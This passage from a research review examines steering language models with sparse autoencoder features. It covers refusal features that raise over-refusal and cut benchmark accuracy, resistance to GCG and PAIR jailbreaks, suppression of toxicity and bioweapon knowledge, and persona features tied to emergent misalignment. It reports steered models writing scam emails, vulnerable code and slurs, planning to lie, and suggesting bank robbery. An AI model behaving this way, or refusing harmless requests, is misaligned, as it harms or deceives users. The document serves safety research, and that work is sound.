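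| Feature 22373 at 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79% | 19% | 58% |
| Both features at 12 | 99% | 90% | 26% |

Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts like those in the WildGuard test set, 10 of them harmful. Clamping feature 22373 to 10 would make the model refuse about 9 of the harmful prompts instead of 6, but also about 400 of the 990 harmless ones instead of 60. Ordinary users would probably see fewer mistaken refusals than this, because many of WildGuard's safe prompts imitate the style of jailbreaks. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increases the refusal rate by another 5 percentage points on unsafe prompts and 27 on safe ones. Later work tries to reduce mistaken refusals. *Single Feature Tips the Balance* uses SAE features to do this, and *REINS* (2026) combines refusal features with suppressing features tied to the harmful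 answer.

Feature 20528 compares well with feature 22373 in the table. Clamping it at 12 lowers MMLU accuracy about as much as clamping feature 22373 at 10, and the model refuses less than half as many safe prompts, though the model also refuses fewer unsafe ones. The difference is larger on GSM8K maths problems, where accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77% with feature 20528 clamped at 12, and to 36% with feature 22373 at the same value.

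Over-refusal does not explain the loss of accuracy, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers. Accuracy fell even in harmless subjects such as marketing, where it dropped from 89% to 41%. It fell less in mathematics, but college mathematics started at only 35%, already close to the level of guessing. The steered model also chose option C far more often than any other option.

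O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the damage was specific to refusal by amplifying feature 216, a Western philosophy feature that was also active in the Molotov cocktail refusal. The model brought up Immanuel Kant when asked how to cancel a mobile subscription. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, it named the computer scientist Alan Turing as their creator. Amplifying this feature could lower benchmark accuracy more than amplifying the refusal feature did.

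This result counts against the idea that a model loses ability because it has become more cautious. It also bears on O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion, in their workshop summary, that refusal features may be entangled with general capabilities. If steering with a philosophy feature does as much harm, the problem is more likely to be strong steering itself, which a better refusal feature might not fix. However, the experiment tested only one comparison feature, from the same SAE and layer. It cannot show whether the damage comes from the size of the change to the residual stream, from the early layer, or from features that each affect more than their labels suggest.

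In the 250-prompt search, steering with the philosophy feature raised the measured refusal rate on safe prompts from 6% to 30% but lowered it on unsafe prompts from 58% to 34%. The classifier may have counted some philosophical digressions as refusals because they did not answer the question. If so, part of the over-refusal measured under strong steering may be a general failure to answer.

### Weaker clamps and other models

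Much of the damage comes from clamping the feature so high. O'Brien and colleagues had more success using weaker clamps against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attacks. A GCG attack adds a string of tokens to a harmful request, optimised to make the model begin its reply with "Sure". Once a model has started to comply, it seldom switches to refusing. O'Brien and colleagues clamped features 22373 and 20528 together at low values to keep the refusal signal active despite the added string.

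Attack strings optimised on Phi-3 Mini succeeded 54% of the time without steering, 13% with both features clamped at 4, and 3% with both at 6. MMLU accuracy fell from 69% to 66% at a clamp of 4 and to 62% at 6, while GSM8K accuracy stayed within two points of the original. This is the best trade-off in the study for steering that is always on. But O'Brien and colleagues optimised the strings on the unsteered model, and an attacker with access to the steered model could optimise new strings against it. They also give no refusal rates for safe prompts at these settings. Low clamps may also not help against attacks written in fluent language, since PAIR still succeeded 82% of the time with feature 22373 at 6.

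Another attempt to limit the damage multiplied the refusal feature's existing activation, so that it would rise most on prompts that already activated it strongly. With a factor of 100, the refusal rate on unsafe XSTest prompts did not change, while the rate on safe ones rose from 22% to 33%. With a factor of 500, the model refused 74% of the safe prompts and scored under 2% on MMLU, far below random guessing. The feature is apparently weakly active on many harmless prompts, including exam questions, so multiplying it does not confine the effect to harmful ones.

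O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, again with an SAE at layer 6, and found two features that raised refusals. The better of them, feature 28305, gave these results:

| Llama 3.1 8B, feature 28305 | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60% | 3% | 8% | 68% | 79% |
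| Clamp 1.5 | 73% | 7% | 6% | 66% | 81% |
| Clamp 2.5 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 59% | 61% |
| Clamp 4 | 84% | 25% | 15% | 40% | 0.4% |

The study's main text reports a 60.65% refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts at a clamp of 2.5, but this is probably a copying error because it matches the GSM8K figure exactly. The appendix gives 8%, which means this setting caused no extra over-refusal on XSTest.

With the feature clamped at 1.5, Llama's refusal rate rises by 13 points on unsafe WildGuard prompts and by 4 points on safe ones, and its MMLU score falls by about 2 points. A developer could reasonably accept those side effects for a modest gain in safety. The useful range is narrow, however. Maths accuracy drops by about 20 points between 1.5 and 2.5, and almost all of the rest is gone by 4. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that Llama shows the same trade-off as Phi-3 Mini, which is true at clamps that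 high.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the one-prompt method to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models. They took candidate features from a refusal to explain how to hack into a computer, chose one for each model, and added a multiple of its direction at layer 18 or 19. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 95% and refusals of safe ones from 3% to 52%. On WildGuard, refusals rose less for unsafe prompts (from 40.5% to 55%) than for safe ones (from 4% to 31%).

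He and colleagues wanted the models to refuse every request, harmful or not, so they did not consider refusals of safe prompts a failure. Their results confirm that the one-prompt method finds features that produce refusals in other models. As a safety measure, though, the feature did worse on WildGuard than the features in Phi-3 Mini and Llama. They also tried random features, which nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe prompts. They interpret this as general disruption of the model, and they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, even if it was nonsense.

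### Steering only flagged prompts

If most of the side effects come from steering on harmless prompts, one remedy is to steer only on suspicious ones. O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 22373 to 12 only when the WildGuard classifier labeled a prompt unsafe. All other prompts went through the unmodified model.

| Phi-3 Mini, feature 22373 at 12 | No steering | Always steered | Steered if flagged |
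|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58% | 96% | 86% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6% | 68% | 9% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 22% | 46% | 22% |
| MMLU accuracy | 69% | 36% | 66% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 36% | 85% |

This kept about three quarters of the gain on unsafe WildGuard prompts and removed nearly all of the side effects. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the model would refuse about 90 harmless ones instead of 400 or more. The rest of the gain was lost on unsafe prompts that the classifier missed.

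It is unclear how much the feature contributes to this result, because O'Brien and colleagues did not test a simpler system that sends a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt. That system would have refused at least as many unsafe prompts, since it would differ from theirs only on flagged prompts and would refuse all of those. *WildGuard* tests a filter of this kind, which checks both prompts and replies, on a different model and set of jailbreaks. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0% to 0.4%.

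Steering might still be gentler than a fixed refusal when the classifier is wrong, because the steered model answers some of the safe prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering when the classifier is uncertain. That would be a more convincing use of the feature, but they have not tried it.

The test also favoured the classifier. Its developers had trained it on prompts from the same collection as the test set, and O'Brien and colleagues used it both to decide when to steer and to judge whether the model had refused. They warn that jailbreaks can evade such classifiers, which would leave the steering off.

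### Overlap between the datasets

The 250 prompts used to choose the feature make up about one in seven of the 1,725 items in the WildGuard test set, which was also used for the main results. Picking the best of 52 features on a small sample tends to overstate how well that feature works, but the effect here is probably small. If about half of the sample was unsafe, chance could move a refusal rate by roughly nine points in either direction, whereas feature 22373 raised the rate by 39 points. The refusal rate on the full test set was also 96%, close to the 97% in the sample.

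A bigger limitation is that the sample and the rest of the test set contain the same kinds of prompt, written by the same process, so high scores on one are weak evidence about requests with a different style. The results on PAIR and Crescendo are better evidence, and they show a benefit, although both attacks used the same five goals.

The SAE's training text also included WildGuard data. About 86% of the 2.6 million training examples came from FineWeb's general web pages, and another 10% were real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The rest were toxic statements about demographic groups (1.45%), synthetic jailbreak prompts (1.65%) and the training portion of WildGuard's dataset (0.5%, roughly 13,000 examples).

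The SAE saw no labels, but it was trained to reconstruct the model's activations on chats, jailbreaks and prompts that closely resemble the test set, which may have helped it form a clean refusal feature. O'Brien and colleagues added the conversations to match their safety tests. They did not train a second SAE on web pages alone, so their results cannot show whether feature 22373 would have appeared without the added chats and jailbreaks.

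## The case for controlling toxic and dangerous output with features

A model that answers instead of refusing may still write insults, explain how to make a virus more infectious, or suggest robbing a bank to someone short of money. Refusal features do not act on this content directly, so researchers have looked for other features that do. They usually suppress these features, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature. Suppressing a feature is appealing compared with fine-tuning because an operator can inspect the feature and see roughly which concept the intervention removes. These experiments also help with a question O'Brien and colleagues left open, because several of the SAEs were trained on ordinary text with no chats or jailbreaks added.

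### Demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that clamping could make Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, write content it normally avoids. Its training usually stops it from writing scam emails, but it wrote one when they amplified a feature for such emails. When they clamped a feature for security vulnerabilities to five times its maximum activation, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow, a bug that attackers often exploit. When they clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it.

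Other features affected honesty. When a user asks the model to forget a word, it normally claims to have done so, although it cannot. Clamping a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. In another test, clamping a secrecy feature to five times its maximum led the model to plan to lie to the user.

Templeton and colleagues found most of these features using one or a few prompts and automatic descriptions of the features. For the vulnerability feature, they used a small set of secure and vulnerable code samples. In a few cases they also computed a dense direction from the same examples, but most of these failed to steer the model even where the feature worked. This is evidence for using features when examples are scarce, though they did not compare the methods systematically.

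Although the SAEs were trained on text like Claude's pretraining data, with no chats in Claude's format, they learned features for biological weapons, fraud, hatred and deception. They also learned a general harm feature, active on text about drugs, card theft and violence. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, this feature contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" in Claude's refusal, according to a gradient-based estimate.

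The demonstrations were individual examples without success rates, and most made the model behave worse. Amplifying a feature until the model writes a scam email does not show that suppressing the feature would prevent a scam email the model would otherwise write. Templeton and colleagues said they had not shown that any of the features were useful for safety, and cautioned that a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

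### Lowering toxicity

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, measured how well suppression works for profanity and insults. They used other researchers' published SAEs on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They do not report what text those SAEs were trained on.

To choose features, they wrote a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory words and ran it through each SAE. They kept the ten features that were active on the most words, then discarded any whose Neuronpedia description looked irrelevant. This left between three and eight features per layer. For constant steering, they subtracted one feature's direction at every token:

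$$x' = x - s\, z_j^{\max}\, d_j,$$

where $z_j^{\max}$ is the highest activation of feature *j* on the SAE's training data and *s* is a strength between 0.5 and 2.5. They scaled by the maximum because the feature is inactive on nearly all text, so its average activation is close to zero and would give too weak a push. In conditional versions, they steered only when a toxic feature was active, either across the whole input or just at the tokens concerned.

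The test used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Each model continued each prompt for 20 tokens, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. Setting the toxic features to zero lowered the average score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, did better in both models.

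Subtracting the direction had a much larger effect. In Gemma, constant steering at strength 2.5 reduced average toxicity to 0.11, and at strengths of 1.5 and above it beat all five alternatives, including DPO, ordinary fine-tuning and a prompt asking for non-toxic text. In GPT-2, steering with one feature reduced toxicity almost to zero at strengths of 2 and above.

At steering strengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all of GPT-2's continuations were incoherent. Incoherent text contains few insults, so a low toxicity score at those strengths is weak evidence of useful control. Conditional steering left more of GPT-2's text at least partly fluent. Gemma's text stayed about as fluent as before under most settings, so its results are better evidence for the method. The difference could come from Gemma's larger size or from its SAE, which uses JumpReLU instead of the ReLU used in GPT-2's SAE. Goyal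 and colleagues did not separate these two effects.

Accuracy on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed in either model. The largest drop in GPT-2 was about 6%, at a strength that made its writing incoherent, so these benchmarks are poor at detecting the damage. A developer would need to check the generated text as well.

The results also depended on how Goyal and colleagues ranked the features. At layer 10 of Gemma, the best feature chosen by how many words activated it lowered toxicity to 0.11 at full strength, while the best one chosen by highest activation lowered it only to 0.32. Both rankings used the same SAE and list of words.

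Toxicity after steering also depended on dictionary size, and was on average 0.062 higher with a Gemma SAE of about 65,000 features than with one of about 16,000. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, since suppressing one narrow feature leaves related ones untouched. Steering with the sum of the toxic features' directions reduced the difference to 0.01.

The SAEs for the base version of Gemma also worked on its chat version, where they reduced average toxicity by up to 0.19 from a starting value of 0.31. The steered chat model could still explain the history of a swear word or why slurs are harmful, though it sometimes altered the word itself. Goyal and colleagues checked this only by reading a few replies. Their definition of toxicity was also narrow. Features chosen with a list of English swear words may not respond to hatred in polite language, and the prompts mainly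 tested for the kind of language used to choose the features.

### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. The researcher supplies a forget set of text about the unwanted subject and a retain set of text about what the model should still know. With an SAE, the researcher uses both sets as selection prompts and targets the features that are active on the forget set but rarely on the retain set.

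In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

Their first experiment used an SAE that they had trained on 120 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The SAE was for the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, and one of its features represented evolution, natural selection and mutation. One WMDP-Bio question is about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. Clamping the feature to zero had no visible effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. At around −20, it gave a wrong answer with equally high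 probability. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only when the clamp went below −30.

A dictionary trained on general web text contained a feature that could be used to suppress an answer about hazardous biology, which counts against the view that the training text must include the dangerous subject. But the feature covers evolution in general, so suppressing it could also affect harmless questions about evolution. The experiment does not show that general web text produces a feature specific to weapons.

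For the larger test, Farrell and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3. The forget set contained text related to biological weapons, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. They discarded features active on more than about 1% of the retain tokens and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the forget set. Whenever one of the top features was active at a token, they clamped it to a negative value.

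The SAE method removed much of the targeted knowledge, but it damaged answers to unrelated questions more than Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) did. RMU is a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on the forget set while preserving them on the retain set. The SAE method harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary web text less than RMU did, so the comparison depends partly on how one measures side effects.

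Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the directions of the biology features mattered. They intervened when those features were active, but pushed the activations along random features' directions instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. The features in that model may have served mainly to detect biology, after which any large disturbance may have been enough to spoil the answer.

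Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, reduced the side effects by looking at the whole input before intervening. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, scores each feature by its mean squared activation on the forget set divided by the same quantity on the retain set. It keeps features in the top 5% by this ratio and, from those, usually takes the 20 with the highest forget-set scores. For each new input *x*, it then computes

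$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens of } x \text{ on which any selected feature is active}}{\text{all tokens of } x}.$$

If this fraction exceeds a threshold, the method clamps all the selected features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The threshold is the value that 95% of the retain texts stay below.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (all numbers here are invented). A question about viruses activates the selected features on 24 of its 60 tokens, a fraction of 0.4, which triggers the clamp. A history question that mentions a plague activates them on 3 of 60 tokens, a fraction of 0.05, so the model answers normally. Farrell and colleagues' method would have intervened at those three tokens.

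Muhamed and colleagues justify the squared activations with a simplified model of a feature's effect. If removing feature *j* shifts the output by an amount proportional to its activation, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then the expected change in the output distribution is

$$\frac{\|u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2],$$

where $u_j$ is the shift per unit of activation. The unknown $u_j$ cancels when the same feature's forget and retain scores are divided. It does not cancel in the later ranking by forget score, so a feature that is very active but has little influence on the output can still rank high.

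The table gives each method's lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among settings that kept at least 99% of the original accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions. The unmodified model scores 100% because the test includes only questions it answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. Guessing would give 25%.

| Gemma 2 2B chat model | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
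| Unmodified | 100% | 100% |
| Static SAE clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Most of the improvement in the trade-off comes from deciding when to intervene. Clamping the same features statically at high values also removed the targeted knowledge, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated questions. The new selection rule also helped, reducing WMDP-Bio accuracy by 8% more on average than Farrell and colleagues' rule.

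The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but not general biology. When Muhamed and colleagues repeated the experiment with hazardous hacking knowledge, they replaced the computer science questions with biology ones. So neither test could detect damage to the subject closest to the knowledge they were suppressing.

Another of their experiments makes such damage more plausible. They chose 20 features by searching Neuronpedia's descriptions for "Biology", without using a forget set, and still outperformed RMU on WMDP-Bio, though they had to try several thresholds to find one that worked. If general biology features are enough, a student asking about ordinary virology might also get worse answers.

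A more closely matched retain set could help. On MUSE, an unlearning benchmark, Muhamed and colleagues used the Harry Potter books as the forget set and a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia as the retain set. The model's score for knowledge of the books fell by 95%, while its score on the encyclopedia rose slightly. In a second test, both sets were BBC news articles, and the score fell by 98.5% on the forget set and 4% on the retain set. Both tests used features from the same public SAE collection, so a suitable pair of datasets can separate closely related material without a specially trained SAE. The method reduced word-for-word repetition of the original texts by only about 45%.

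The guardrail also withstood some attempts to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning. When Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on the WMDP-Bio test questions, its accuracy quickly recovered and passed that of the original model fine-tuned in the same way. With the guardrail active during both fine-tuning and use, accuracy stayed near guessing for about seven of the ten passes through the data. This protection works only if users reach the model through a company's service, because the knowledge remains in the weights and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the SAE.

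As with O'Brien and colleagues' steering of flagged prompts, the comparison did not include a system that declines every flagged input. Such a system would protect the same questions and tell users it was withholding an answer, whereas clamping can produce a confident wrong answer.

### Persona features in misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it harmful in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to general questions after training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi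 scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning had strengthened something the model already represented. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, using a subset of its pretraining data. They then gave the model 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, including one that asked what it would do as ruler of the world. They steered with each of the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most, and selected ten based on how often the model gave malicious, illegal or unethical advice. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the replies were incoherent.

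The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly represents what the researchers call a toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. It ranked only tenth by increase in activation, so that ranking alone would not have identified it as the best control. The feature was active in all the misaligned models they examined, including ones trained on different subjects. However, they measured steering on the same 44 prompts they had used to pick the candidates, so its effect on other questions is less certain.

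This is stronger evidence than the Claude demonstrations, since suppressing the feature reduced harmful behaviour that had arisen through training. Steering may not be the best remedy, though. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment, without requiring any adjustment while the model runs. The feature may be more useful as a warning, because in some cases its activation rose before misalignment appeared in the sampled answers.

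*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering misaligned models the other way reduced their rate of misaligned answers almost to its original level.

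They also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm. That helps explain why Wang and colleagues could find a toxic persona without adding safety data to their SAE's training text. Fictional villains are much more common on the web than chatbots declining requests, so a dictionary trained on ordinary text may represent harmful characters better than it represents refusal.

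### Finding gaps in safety training data

Features can also influence a model's output through its training data. *Qwen-Scope* trained its SAEs on the Qwen team's own pretraining data and used a few toxicity features as a simple classifier, which flags a text if any of them is active. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was above 0.90 on English text. Features chosen with English examples also worked well in Russian and French but less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic, so the language of the examples matters even when the SAE stays the same.

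The team's steering examples concern language and writing style, not harmful content. For safety, they used features to decide which new training examples to write. They took an SAE for layer 30 of Qwen3-8B and looked for safety-related features that a sample of existing safety data never activated. GPT-4 wrote prompts based on the descriptions of these features, including versions disguised as jailbreaks. The team kept a prompt only if it activated the intended feature, then added a refusal if the prompt was harmful or a helpful answer if it wasn't.

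They fine-tuned the model on general instructions plus 8,000 safety examples from different sources:

| Safety examples | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without feature targets | 20% | 36% | 72% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic with feature targets | 24% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
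| 120,000 existing | 21% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Training on 8,000 feature-targeted examples gave nearly the same safety accuracy as training on 120,000 existing ones. This accuracy averages the share of attacks resisted and the share of harmless prompts answered. The whole gain came from the model refusing fewer harmless prompts, but attacks succeeded slightly more often than with either of the other 8,000-example mixtures.

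## The case that the autoencoder's training text decides which features exist

An SAE can learn a feature only from the activations it receives during training. Some researchers conclude that choosing the training text comes first, because selection prompts cannot find a refusal feature in a dictionary that lacks one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their SAE on text that included chats and jailbreaks, then searched the SAE for refusal features. But the features for hazardous biology and toxic personas came from SAEs trained on ordinary text. Supporters of this position attribute the difference to how often each concept appears in each kind of text.

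### How frequency affects the dictionary

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, and training adjusts them to lower the average loss over all tokens. The value of a feature therefore depends on how much it lowers the loss when it is active and on how often it is active. Roughly,

$$\text{value of feature } i \approx p_i\, g_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which the concept is present and $g_i$ is the average fall in the loss on those tokens, after subtracting the sparsity penalty. This is a simplification, since features overlap and training adjusts all of them together instead of ranking them. But it shows how a rare concept can lose its place even if a dedicated feature would reconstruct it very well.

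In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the end of a harmful request to a chat assistant appears once per 100,000 tokens of web text and once per 500 tokens of chat. A feature for this concept competes with a feature for academic citations for the last free place in the dictionary.

| Concept | Fall in loss when present | Frequency in web text | Value in web text | Frequency in chat | Value in chat |
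|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a harmful request | 40 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 | 1 in 500 | 0.08 |
| Academic citation | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.005 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.0002 |

The citation feature is worth 12.5 times as much as the harmful-request feature on web text, although it helps less each time it is active. On chat, the harmful-request feature is worth 400 times as much as the citation feature. An SAE trained in the same way on the same language model would therefore learn different features from web text than from chat.

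The concept is not missing from the web text in this example. As Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, point out, a feature that occurs with probability *p* is absent from *U* independent samples with probability

$$(1-p)^U.$$

In 400 million tokens of web text, the harmful-request concept would appear about 4,000 times and would almost certainly not be absent. The SAE fails to learn a feature for it because other concepts are more common. A concept that appears once per billion tokens has about a 67% chance of being absent from the same text. If it is absent, repeating the text cannot help, because the SAE never receives an example. The formula is only a guide, since neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent samples.

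A common concept may also take up more than one of an SAE's limited number of features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates this for concepts that vary continuously, using points on a circle as a toy example. With 4 features, an SAE approximates the circle crudely. With 8 and then 24, the approximation gets closer, as each feature covers a smaller arc. If adding features for a common concept keeps lowering the loss, an SAE may do that instead of learning rarer features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for training SAEs on a single field, in its case medicine, because the number of features is limited.

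### Concept frequency in Claude's dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency relates to whether it has a feature in each of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), using only concepts that a single unambiguous word can express. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

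Elements that the training text mentions often almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The other three categories followed much the same curve. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}.$$

The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues would expect to need a dictionary with about a billion live features for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

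In the invented example, which has a dictionary of 32,768 live features, the rule puts the threshold near one occurrence in 33,000 tokens. A concept that appears once per 100,000 tokens would probably have no feature of its own, while one that appears once per 500 tokens almost certainly would. This is a long extrapolation, because the rule comes from dictionaries with millions of features and concepts with one-word names, while the example has a small dictionary and a concept that no single word expresses.

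A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. Steering the model towards New York City would then require amplifying both features, which would also push it towards Chicago and Buffalo. If a dictionary represents refusal as a similar combination, clamping a single feature will not control refusal without affecting other concepts.

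A dictionary can also lack features for many concepts the model can use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

These results cannot show that the SAE's training text determines which features exist. The SAEs' text was very similar to the text Anthropic had trained Claude on, so a concept that was rare for the SAE was also rare for the model. Claude may represent rarely mentioned elements less distinctly. Separating the two explanations requires changing the SAE's text while keeping the language model the same.

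### Adding text on a rare subject

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind on the same model. Bricken, Marcus and two colleagues looked for features specific to biological weapons but found few, even in the dictionary with 34 million features. The most relevant concerned supplies for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training mixture.

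The features became more specific. The feature that best predicted harmful biology prompts now responded to discussions of modifying pathogens, and another important feature responded to the dispersal of viral particles. Since Claude had not changed, it must already have represented these distinctions, and the earlier dictionary lacked features for them. Anthropic later used features from such SAEs in classifiers for biological weapons prompts.

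The researchers see oversampling as a way around what they call the feature coverage problem. A dictionary with a feature for everything a model represents might take more computing power than training the model did, so it makes sense to focus the available features on subjects that matter for safety. But the evidence is thin, consisting of a description of the top features before and after the change, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole update like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. The evidence also concerns detection, so it is unclear whether the more specific features would steer the model any better.

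The frequency argument suggests that even a modest amount of added text could be enough. In the invented example, a mixture of 90% web text and 10% chat would contain the end of a harmful request with a frequency of

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{500} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}800}.$$

That is about 21 times the frequency in web text alone. The harmful-request feature's value rises to 0.0084 and now exceeds that of the citation feature, which falls only slightly, to 0.0045. Real conversations made up about 10% of O'Brien and colleagues' training examples. If real text behaves anything like the example, that share could have determined whether their autoencoder learned its refusal feature, though they did not test this.

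### Two SAEs for one chat model

In the most direct test of this position, from 2024, four researchers trained two SAEs on the middle-layer activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. One SAE's training text came from the Pile and the other's from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both had the same ReLU design and settings, with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens each. The researchers put both kinds of text into Qwen's chat format, wrapping each Pile passage as if a user had sent it. Both datasets then contained the special tokens that mark conversation turns, so any difference between the SAEs had to come from the text between those tokens.

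They first reported standard measures of quality, including explained variance and the share of the model's predictive ability that remains when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. On the second measure, 0% is as bad as setting the activations to zero and 100% means no loss.

| Training text | Test text | Active features per token | Explained variance | Predictive ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
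| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81% | 96% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75% | 95% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74% | 94% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 81% | 97% |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, but the differences were modest. Someone choosing an SAE by these numbers could reasonably conclude that the Pile SAE was nearly as good for chat.

These numbers are averages over all tokens, though, and refusal depends on very few of them. Suppose one token in 500 marks the end of a harmful request, and an SAE explains 40% of the variance at those tokens instead of 80%. If all tokens vary equally, its overall score falls by only 0.08 percentage points, which is too little to notice. The researchers therefore designed tests specifically for refusal.

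#### Rebuilding the refusal direction

They first computed the refusal direction *r* from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Then they passed the same activations through each SAE and computed the difference again from the reconstructions:

$$\hat r = \sum_i \left(\bar z_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i .$$

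Mayne and colleagues suggest this subtraction, which cancels the SAE's constant term, instead of feeding a difference vector directly into an encoder.

The researchers compared the rebuilt direction with the original in two ways:

$$\cos(r, \hat r) = \frac{r \cdot \hat r}{\|r\|\,\|\hat r\|}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \frac{\|r - \hat r\|^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors, while relative error also depends on their lengths. If the rebuilt vector pointed in the right direction but were half as long as the original, the cosine similarity would be 1 and the relative error 0.25. The chat SAE did much better than the Pile SAE on both measures, even though it used fewer features per token on chat text.

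#### How many features it takes

A faithful reconstruction is of little use for steering if it takes hundreds of features, so the researchers also measured how concentrated the refusal direction was in each dictionary. They ranked the features by the size of the difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless instructions and kept the top *k*. A linear regression then chose the weights that brought the sum of those features' directions as close as possible to *r*:

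$$\min_{c_1, \dots, c_k} \frac{\left\|\, r - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j d_j \right\|^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

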